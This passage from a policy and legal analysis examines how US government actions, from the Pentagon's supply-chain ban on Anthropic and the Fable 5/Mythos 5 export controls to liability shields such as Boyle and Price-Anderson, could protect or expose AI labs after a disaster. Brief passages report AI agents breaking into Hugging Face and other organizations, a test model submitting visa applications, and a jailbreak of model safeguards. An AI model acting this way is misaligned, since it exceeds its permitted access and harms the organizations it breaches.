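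In September the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on a provision covering the risk that any person might "otherwise manipulate" a product. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail.

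The majority and Lin also disagreed about what had provoked the government. According to Mondaq, the majority concluded that it was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, which was unrelated to its public advocacy. The majority called the Pentagon's failure to give the legally required advance notice a harmless error.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported that at the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. Rao, however, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the same hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description would fit any frontier lab's models, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other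 AI models of this kind.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision.

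The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's original order. A contractor may have to keep Claude out of its work for the Pentagon, but only once a contracting officer applies the ban to that work. It can generally still use Claude in unrelated business, according to Mondaq. This greatly reduces the threat to Anthropic's income.

### How hard was Claude to replace?

In March, many people expected the removal to be slow. Anthropic was then the only lab with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, and the department had taken eighteen months to vet it for a top-secret clearance. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Military Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take twelve to eighteen months (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). Maven relied on instructions and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool.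 American forces were also using Claude in the war with Iran, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving that work to other models (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

Some military users stalled, hoping the two sides would settle. Others went back to doing Claude's tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel. In June the Pentagon was still testing replacements.

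On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier, according to Vincent. By early October the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to a spokesperson quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The removal took about seven months from Trump's order, roughly a month longer than the original 180-day deadline allowed but well under the low end of Saunders's estimate. Amodei had offered to help with the handover, which a bankrupt or uncooperative supplier might not do.

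It is less clear how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had written the memo that justified removing Anthropic, so he had an interest in calling the switch a success. In March, a contractor had told Military Times that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Another official told Vincent that Claude, on a home computer, could do in twenty minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the government's AI platform more than the models, so the comparison is weak evidence about Claude's competitors.

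The conditions that seemed to protect Anthropic now protect any single lab much less. The Pentagon no longer relies on one source. Michael said its earlier dependence on a single model would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because the leading lab can change from month to month. He wants several suppliers, and having them makes each one easier to drop.

Slow qualification still protects the labs that have already passed from newcomers, but it gives them little protection from each other. Agencies also have to retest AI models more often than boosters. Anthropic has to replace a deployed Claude model with a newly trained one rather than update it like ordinary software, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. If the Pentagon must repeat much of this testing whenever it adopts a better model, switching to a competitor adds less work than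 it would for hardware that stays the same for decades.

Integration into classified systems slowed the removal and would slow another one, but it protects the model more than the company that made it. Unlike NASA, which needed Thiokol to keep supplying boosters, the Pentagon could in principle keep using an installed model after its maker had closed, as long as the cloud company hosting it stayed in business. The Pentagon would eventually want a better model, and by then another lab might be able to supply one.

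### Who defended the supplier?

Government users who depend on a product can do little to protect its maker when the head of their department wants it gone. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. But a serving Pentagon official told Military Times that people were complying with the removal because "no one wants to end their career over this".

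One agency's support for a lab does not bind other agencies. In June, the Commerce Department put an export control on Mythos 5 despite the government's interest in an earlier version, Mythos. After a disaster, one agency might privately argue for leniency toward a lab while others cut it off. NASA was in a stronger position to protect Thiokol because it sponsored the shuttle.

The Pentagon's memo on removing Claude allowed exemptions for critical missions with "no viable alternative", subject to approval by the department's chief information officer. Such an exemption would keep a particular system in use after an accident, but it would not restore the supplier's reputation or compensate the people harmed by the accident.

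### An accident instead of a dispute

The Pentagon removed Claude over a contract dispute, while the product was working well. Hegseth did not complain at the February meeting that Anthropic's models were unsafe or insecure, and the California court found that government users had given Claude good reviews. The case is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon can replace a lab, but weaker evidence that it would want to after an accident.

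A lab that had accepted the Pentagon's terms might get more help than Anthropic did. Pentagon officials would have no quarrel with the company, and they could argue that a disaster involving a commercial model was weak evidence about the version they used. Claude Gov, for example, has different safeguards from the commercial product. The department might also have no time for an orderly handover, since officials could not wait seven months if a model seemed too dangerous to keep running. The lab's best argument for staying would be that the department still depended on it.

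A serious flaw would give officials a reason to end a contract that they lacked in February, and the September ruling makes it easier to do so. If ordinary training can count as manipulation, the Pentagon might exclude a lab whose training methods had produced a dangerous model without having to prove bad intent. This is a possible extension of the court's reasoning, since the case did not involve an accident. Agencies can also suspend a company from new federal contracts for misconduct, as the Environmental Protection Agency did to BP after its 2010 oil spill.

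The closest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The Pentagon does not appear to have suspended OpenAI over the break-in. In September Michael praised ChatGPT's performance on Maven, and the department had recently made versions of ChatGPT and Grok available on its general AI platform, according to Vincent. A civilian agency could have suspended a contract more quietly, so the Pentagon's conduct doesn't show how the rest of the government responded.

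Anthropic also disclosed that month that its models had breached three organizations. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is harder to interpret because it was already removing Claude for other reasons. OpenAI's case suggests that a lab on good terms with the Pentagon can remain a supplier after a serious incident, at least when nobody has died and the damage is limited. Lawmakers may attach more conditions to supplying the Pentagon. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, and such reports would give the Pentagon earlier warning that it might need to switch suppliers.

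## Executive orders and emergency powers

A president can act faster than Congress and can overrule any department, as Trump did in February when he told the whole government to stop using Claude. After a disaster, a president could use the same authority to try to save a lab. The available powers are mostly useful for gaining time, and none provides compensation for victims.

### What a president can do

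The quickest way for the government to help a company is to not enforce the law against it. Federal agencies choose which violations to pursue, and judges have rarely second-guessed a decision not to act since the Supreme Court's 1985 ruling in *Heckler v. Chaney*. In January 2025, Trump used this power to help a technology company when he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce a law banning the video app TikTok under its Chinese owner. He extended the reprieve several times, but the law remained in effect. Because the government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty, a later administration could still penalize a company that relied on such a promise.

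A president can also help a lab get back on schedule by speeding up federal permits, as Trump ordered for large data centers in July 2025. But towns control zoning, and states regulate much of the electricity supply. Faster federal permits would not require the Ohio communities that restricted data centers in November to change their rules.

Agencies can give a lab money directly by buying more from it with funds that Congress has already provided, and sometimes by buying a share of the company. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and guaranteed a minimum price for some of its output. The $400 million was a large sum for a mining company, but it would replace a little over two days of Anthropic's revenue at the July 2026 rate.

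Finally, a president can publicly defend the company. An early statement that the country needed the lab, or that a foreign enemy had caused the disaster, might calm investors and discourage officials from acting on their own. James Webb did something similar for Apollo, but he ran the program he was defending. A president has no such tie to a lab, and his support can change a great deal within months. Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic in February and signed a joint commitment with its chief executive in September.

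### The Defense Production Act

The president's strongest power to keep production going comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president, usually through a department, place a priority order that a company must accept and fill ahead of its other work. The company's suppliers must then prioritize the parts needed for that order. A lab filling a priority order could therefore get chips ahead of other buyers. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the president could use it without a war.

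A priority order would protect the technology more than the company. The model would keep running for the government, which would pay for what it used, while commercial customers waited. A lab short of computing power might have to turn some customers away. Liability law would determine whether obeying the order also protected the lab in court.

The nearest precedent is from the Covid pandemic. In April 2020, after outbreaks among workers closed several meatpacking plants, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act and gave his agriculture secretary authority over meat production. Many plants reopened within weeks. Families of workers who died still sued Tyson Foods, one of the largest meat companies. So a president can use the act to keep an industry open while people are dying, at least when the alternative is a food shortage. Few people would feel the loss of one AI model as quickly as a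 food shortage, since they could switch to another model.

The act also allows loans and purchase commitments, but only with money Congress has supplied. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

So far, the government has turned to the act to control AI labs. President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 used it to make developers report on the training of their most powerful models. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic but chose the supply-chain risk designation instead, so no court decided whether the act can force a lab to drop its usage restrictions. Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse a priority order if the buyer rejects the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were regular terms, because they had applied to military users from the start.

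### What an order cannot do

An executive order is an instruction to the government's staff, and it needs a basis in the Constitution or in a law. In 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The army needed steel for weapons, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize the mills. Under that ruling, an industry's importance does not give the president powers that Congress has withheld.

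A president can't cancel private lawsuits by order. The closest exception is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the president take American companies' claims against Iran out of American courts and send them to an international tribunal. This was part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. The court relied partly on Congress's long history of accepting presidents' settlements of claims against foreign governments. A family suing an American lab has no claim against a foreign government, so a president would struggle to apply the ruling to the family's lawsuit.

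An executive order also cannot override state law by itself. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), targeted state AI laws, but displacing them takes an act of Congress or a court ruling based on existing federal law. A state attorney general could therefore sue a lab immediately after a disaster, regardless of any order the president had signed.

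Executive orders also can't create new funding. Trump's June order on AI security told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share information about software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. An order is a very poor way to compensate thousands of people when the funding for even one information-sharing office is unclear.

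The last limit is that a new president can revoke an order on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Trump's term ends in January 2029. The widows of the Apollo 1 astronauts settled five years after the fire, and lawsuits over a much larger disaster could easily take longer.

Some presidential acts do last. A signed settlement, like the one NASA made with Thiokol, normally binds later administrations. Pardons are also permanent, and companies can receive them. In March 2025 Trump pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. But a pardon covers only federal crimes, and a lab's largest losses would probably come from civil suits.

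### The June order on frontier models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a three-step review of new models. First, the National Security Agency tests how well a model can hack and decides whether to call it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Finally, the developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, so that power grid operators and banks, for example, can prepare their defenses.

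The review is voluntary. The order says that nothing in the section creating the review authorizes a mandatory license for new models. It also directs the government to protect the developer's secrets during testing, which is useful to a lab but unrelated to disasters.

The order gives a lab no legal protection. Under its terms, it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a lab could not demand leniency because its model had passed the review. The lab might tell a jury that the government had tested the model and raised no objection, which could help show that the lab had taken reasonable care. The jury would probably also hear that the tests covered hacking. Those tests would be weak evidence of reasonable care if, for example, the model had helped someone make a biological weapon.

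Another section of the order could hurt a lab because it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The section makes no exception for developers, but a lab whose agents had escaped its control would have a defense under computer crime laws, which generally require intent.

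In early August, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the resulting rules were not made public and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Secrecy may be sensible when the rules describe tests for dangerous abilities, but it also makes it hard for labs to prove publicly that they followed the rules.

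### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page document with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it commits each company to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into computer systems.
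2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it says only that turning the four layers into law may make sense "over time".

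Unlike NASA's settlement with Thiokol, the Accord contains no government promise to the companies. It starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, so even with the president's signature, it would give a lab little support for seeking government protection after a disaster.

The Accord may even increase a lab's legal risk. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that regulators and private plaintiffs could accuse a company of deceptive practices if it broke its commitments. A listed company could also face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if its public promises misled investors. That risk now applies to Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November. Arnold & Porter adds that the commitments could become a measure of reasonable care, even for companies that never signed.

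A lab that had followed all four layers could use that measure in its own defense. But the layers also create records, so if an outside auditor had warned of the flaw that caused a disaster and the board committee had done nothing, the victims' lawyers would have written evidence of it. The Accord therefore helps careful labs more than careless ones, which is probably what its supporters want.

The companies' agreement to set standards together could also expose them to antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the labs' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Defense Production Act has a procedure for approving cooperation between competitors, and companies that follow it get a defense against antitrust claims. This procedure would be one of the few ways for the administration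 to protect joint safety work in an emergency without a new law.

### Executive Order 14434

On the same day, Trump issued Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the whole text and explains that the new name was meant to improve the technology's poor public image. The order is therefore an example of a president speaking for the industry. The new name doesn't seem to have helped so far. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53% of respondents preferred the old term and 9% the new one. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered people who used the old term "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty.

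Arnold & Porter note that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private companies. It also gives labs no protection, and it repeats the June order's clause denying any enforceable right. It required the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, by late November. A new definition could bring some products under existing federal AI laws and take others out, but only if Congress adopted it.

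### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Clayton chairs, on 4 October. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified removing Claude. The group's job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, according to Trump's announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

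The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. It agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force's own report to Trump is also supposed to consider the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

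This is the closest thing the labs have to a single office in Washington, but its announced tasks do not include funding a lab or keeping one running through a stoppage. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. The same weakness would limit any help it offered a company, since Trump could dissolve it as easily as he created it.

The Force gives labs no legal protection. In its first message to them that week, its leaders warned that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building a system for labs to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, and the charter reportedly raises the possibility of requiring these reports by law. Crowell & Moring describe the Federal Trade Commission, which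 Ferguson heads, as one of the regulators investigating alleged AI harms more aggressively. A lab that asks the Force for help after a disaster might be talking to the people investigating it.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 export controls

In June 2026 the government stopped a lab's two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on a few hours' notice. Both were versions of the same system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards, especially against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available to a smaller group of users.

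The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from both models, and the company switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence.

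The order may not have been a complete surprise. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

The administration said it feared hostile users could bypass the safeguards and misuse the models. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a jailbreak, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Officials may also have worried that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos's hacking abilities, but this claim comes from anonymous sources.

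Neither Anthropic's statement nor Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* identifies the exact regulation behind the order. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act's rules, the Commerce Department can notify a single company by letter of a new license requirement. The act also exempts most such decisions from the usual federal procedures for public comment and court review. If the order relied on this act, Anthropic would have had much more trouble challenging it in court than it had challenging the supply-chain designation before Judge Lin.

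Anthropic complied and objected the same day. It said the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws. It argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear, fair process set by law and based on technical facts.

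The US government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, but this cooperation did not protect the model afterwards. The June order's refusal to create a mandatory license did not protect it either, because that refusal applied only to the review process and another clause left every department's existing legal powers in place. Commerce could therefore impose a license requirement on Anthropic without contradicting the president's order.

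Late in June, the government allowed more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that his department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

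Fable returned on 1 July, with usage capped at no more than half the normal weekly limit for the first week. Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release. The review remained formally voluntary, but after the shutdown Anthropic had a strong reason to take part.

The government slowed OpenAI too, though by request and not by order. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners and delayed the full launch. Altman said he did not consider this the best process. After Anthropic's experience, any lab would think carefully before refusing such a request.

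### Does strategic value protect a lab or expose it?

A government that considers a technology strategic has reason to help the companies that make it, because it might lose the technology, and reason to restrict them, because someone else might steal or misuse it. The government imposed the June controls for the second reason. The day it lifted them, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Few people who accept that comparison would leave the models entirely to private companies.

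Outside the government, Richards and Arrington (2026) observe in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that people now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset instead of ordinary commercial software, and they call for independent oversight. In response to the June shutdown, some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to develop its own AI. So American labs could also lose some foreign customers because of the government's control, even in years without a disaster.

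The export control in the June case formally concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could comply only by shutting out Americans as well. After a disaster inside the United States, the Commerce Department could use the same power to halt a model without waiting for a new law, as long as it had a plausible national security reason. A lab that could check its users' nationalities might keep its American customers, but it would still have to keep its own foreign researchers away from the model.

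The main reply to this argument is that the stop ended in cooperation and was short, with both models back within three weeks. Several news outlets thought the government changed its mind because of industry criticism and the fear of helping foreign rivals, although The Next Web notes that officials never gave that explanation. If those outlets were right, the race argument worked as the labs would hope, because the government saw a disadvantage in keeping a leading American model offline. The episode also doesn't seem to have done Anthropic lasting harm, since investors welcomed its shares in November.

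That reply is persuasive about June, when the dispute was over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor and Lutnick could accept promises about future security because nobody had died. After a disaster, officials would need much stronger assurances before letting a model return, and investigators might take months to find the cause.

Anthropic also did not get the kind of support that NASA gave Thiokol after halting the company's production. The reported terms of Anthropic's return included no payment for lost sales and no promise of help if the government shut the models down again.

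## Who pays for the harm: immunity, indemnity and liability caps

A president could gain a lab some time after a disaster, but victims and their families would still sue. The lab's survival might then depend on whether it could pass the cost to someone else. American law treats governments and companies very differently when they cause deaths.

### Why lawsuits rarely ruin a government program

The rule that shielded NASA from lawsuits is called sovereign immunity. Congress partly waived it in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the United States when a federal employee's negligence injures them. A judge hears these cases without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. Most of the money for awards comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, so even a large award usually doesn't reduce the agency's own budget.

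The act also keeps immunity for "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that require judgment about public policy. The Supreme Court applied this exception in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), after a ship loaded with fertilizer from a government program exploded at Texas City, Texas, in April 1947 and killed more than 500 people. Victims said officials had been careless about how the fertilizer was made, bagged and shipped. The court ruled against them because those choices were part of planning the program. Congress later chose to provide compensation and controlled the amount, which came to about $17 million.

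The exception doesn't protect an official who breaks a mandatory rule. If a law required the National Security Agency to run a certain test on every new AI model and the agency failed to test one, victims might have a case. But the current review is voluntary and leaves most decisions to the agency's judgment. People who sued the government for failing to stop a dangerous model would therefore probably lose, leaving the lab as the main defendant.

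Members of the armed forces have even less recourse. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), they and their families cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from military service. Michael Smith, the pilot killed in the Challenger disaster, was a naval officer, so the courts dismissed his widow's suit against the government, but she could still pursue Thiokol.

### The contractor defense

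Private firms can get some of this protection, but only by meeting conditions. The table lists the five main routes and how far each could cover a general-purpose AI model sold to the public.

| Legal device | Who qualifies? | What does it give? | Could it cover a commercial AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contractor defense | Suppliers whose design the government specified and approved | A defense against claims about the design | Rarely |
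| Public Law 85-804 | Contractors facing an unusually hazardous risk | Government payment of losses that insurance doesn't cover | No, only work under the contract |
| Price-Anderson Act | Nuclear operators and their suppliers | Shared insurance and a cap on liability | Only if it contributed to a nuclear accident |
| SAFETY Act | Sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology | A cap on liability after a terrorist attack | Yes, for the approved use |
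| Defense Production Act, section 707 | Firms obeying an order under the act | Immunity for the results of obeying | Only for harm that obeying the order caused |

The government contractor defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because the escape hatch opened outward and water pressure held it shut. His father sued the manufacturer. The Supreme Court reasoned that the government's choice of a design is itself a discretionary function, and that suppliers would raise their prices if juries could punish them for following it. It held that a supplier escapes liability for a design defect if it can show three things:

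1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025) writes in *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor* that contractors that meet all three elements have largely been free from liability since 1988. The first element is the hardest for an AI lab to meet. The court in *Boyle* gave the example of an official who orders a stock helicopter by model number. If the hatch happens to open outward, the manufacturer has no defense, because the government has shown no particular interest in that feature. A department that buys access to an existing AI model is in much the same position as that official.

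Selling to the military does not by itself give a company immunity. The government contractor defense depends partly on whether the military specified the product's design. The makers of Agent Orange, a defoliant that the military ordered to its own formula during the Vietnam War, won on this defense in a federal appeals court in 2008. 3M lost on it in 2020, when a federal judge found that the military had not specified the design of earplugs that veterans blamed for hearing loss. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle the claims.

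A frontier lab would also struggle to say what its specifications were, because training produces behavior that the model's makers cannot fully predict or describe. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the American approach to military AI "regulation by contract", but the terms that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over concerned what the military could do with Claude and included little about how Anthropic should build it. The lab would have a much better argument if its contract set out the required behavior in detail, with tests for each requirement. But if the model then failed to behave as specified, the lab would lose on the second element.

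The defense is narrower still in the western states. The federal appeals court that covers California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, has limited it to military equipment. Courts elsewhere have been more willing to apply the defense to civilian goods that the government designed.

### Does procurement law already shield AI companies?

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy paper dated 17 November 2026, claims that legal protections written for weapons and military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, "even for risks they should have anticipated and addressed". It cites no statute or case to support this claim. The paper is unsigned, but its appeals to national courage suggest that a politician or campaign group wrote it.

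The contractor defense best fits what the paper describes. *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, a legal analysis of AI companies' defense work, likewise says that *Boyle* gives contractors meaningful protection. The paper correctly notes that the third element of *Boyle* requires a supplier to warn only of dangers it actually knew about. A lab could therefore keep the defense if it carelessly failed to discover a flaw, but would lose it if it found the flaw and said nothing. This gives labs a reason not to look too hard for flaws, even though the Supreme Court included the warning requirement to discourage contractors from hiding what they knew.

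The claim is much weaker on the first element. According to the paper, the Pentagon rushed commercial AI into military use without the standards and independent testing it requires for weapons. If that is true, officials have probably not approved precise specifications for most of these models, and the defense would usually fail. The protection is real for a model built to detailed military requirements, doubtful for a lightly adapted commercial model, and almost irrelevant to ordinary customers.

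The paper's remedy could strengthen the protection the paper objects to. Under its proposal, federal agencies would set hazard levels with required safeguards, and federal examiners would work inside the labs to check the safeguards while the companies build their models. A lab could later cite those requirements as specifications the government wrote and approved. The paper also proposes civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly ignore warning signs or misrepresent their systems. Congress would need to say whether a company that followed the government's standards, but was careless in some other way, could still use the contractor defense.

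### When the government promises to pay

If the government indemnified a lab, the lab could still lose a lawsuit, but the government would pay. The main law is Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, which allows defense contracts to include terms that ordinary procurement law would forbid. A department head can agree to cover losses that insurance doesn't, if they result from a risk that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The agreement doesn't apply if the company's senior managers acted with willful misconduct or in bad faith. The Army made such an agreement with the maker of its anthrax vaccine in 1998.

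The Pentagon could in principle give a lab the same promise for a model that helps control weapons. The promise would cover only claims arising from that contract. If the commercial version of the model caused a disaster among ordinary users, the lab would have to pay for it.

The same law gives officials a less familiar power that is closer to a rescue. When a loss on a defense contract threatens a company that the government considers essential to national defense, officials can change the contract in the company's favor and get nothing in return. They must notify Congress of large commitments. Anthropic might have qualified as essential at the start of 2026, when only its models ran on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so officials would find it harder to call any one of them essential. The loss would also still have to come from a defense contract.

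### A shared fund like the nuclear industry's

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the best-known American arrangement for a private industry whose accidents might exceed any company's ability to pay. Congress wanted private nuclear power, but manufacturers and utilities were unwilling to risk bankruptcy. The act now works in three steps:

1. Each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance.
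2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge.
3. Beyond that total, roughly $16 billion, the companies owe nothing more, and Congress has promised to consider what else is needed to compensate victims.

After a serious accident, companies can also lose the defense that they were not at fault, so victims can collect without proving negligence. Victims get paid faster, but in exchange the total they can collect is limited.

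The act covers suppliers as well as plant owners, so an AI lab whose model contributed to a reactor accident might already be covered. Congress would have to pass a new law to protect labs after any other kind of AI disaster.

Under such a law, labs could share the cost, but it would be split among far fewer labs than there are nuclear reactors. If five frontier labs built a $16 billion fund in equal shares, each would contribute $3.2 billion. At its July 2026 rate, Anthropic earned that much revenue in about eighteen days. The largest labs could therefore afford this, but each would be insuring competitors that may take greater risks. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, that would put frontier labs' money at stake, enforce standards and have the labs review each other's incidents. Labs could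 form one without waiting for Congress, but private insurance cannot take away a victim's right to sue for more than the policy pays.

Before agreeing to a cap, Congress would also have to decide what counts as an AI accident. Radiation usually leaves evidence of its source, but a cyberattack might involve a model's developer, a criminal who misused the model and a utility that neglected its software. All three would want the cap to apply to them.

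### Terrorism and government orders

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is the only existing law that could plausibly protect a commercial AI product without a government contract. After September 11, companies hesitated to sell security technology because they feared lawsuits if it failed to stop an attack. Under the act, the Department of Homeland Security can approve a technology and limit the seller's liability to an amount of insurance it sets. A higher level of approval adds a presumption that the government contractor defense applies, even if the seller has no government customers. Software can qualify, since the department approved products from the cybersecurity company FireEye in 2015.

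A lab could seek approval for a model that finds flaws in banks' software. If the model were approved, the limit would apply to claims that it had failed to stop an attack, provided that the secretary of homeland security declared the attack an act of terrorism. If terrorists used the same lab's chatbot to plan the attack, the law would not help the lab, because it protects only technology used to defend against terrorism. It also wouldn't cover an accident in which a lab lost control of its own AI agents.

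Section 707 of the Defense Production Act gives companies immunity from liability for obeying an order under that act. Unlike most of the act's powers, it does not expire. It would be most useful to a lab that had to give the government computing power it had promised to commercial customers, because those customers could not collect damages for the interruption. It would probably protect a lab less if a model supplied under an order made a fatal error, because the order required the lab to supply the model, but the victims would be suing over the defect.

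The immunity in section 707 gives companies a defense in court but no right to reimbursement. The Supreme Court ruled this in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), after the makers of Agent Orange, who had produced it under government orders, asked the government to repay what they had spent on settlements with veterans.

A speech or a general executive order is not enough to trigger section 707's protection. When the families of meatpacking workers who had died sued Tyson Foods, the company argued that it had kept its plants open under federal direction. Two federal appeals courts rejected that argument in 2021 and 2022 and sent the cases back to state courts. A lab would want a written, binding order before relying on section 707.

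### One error, three victims

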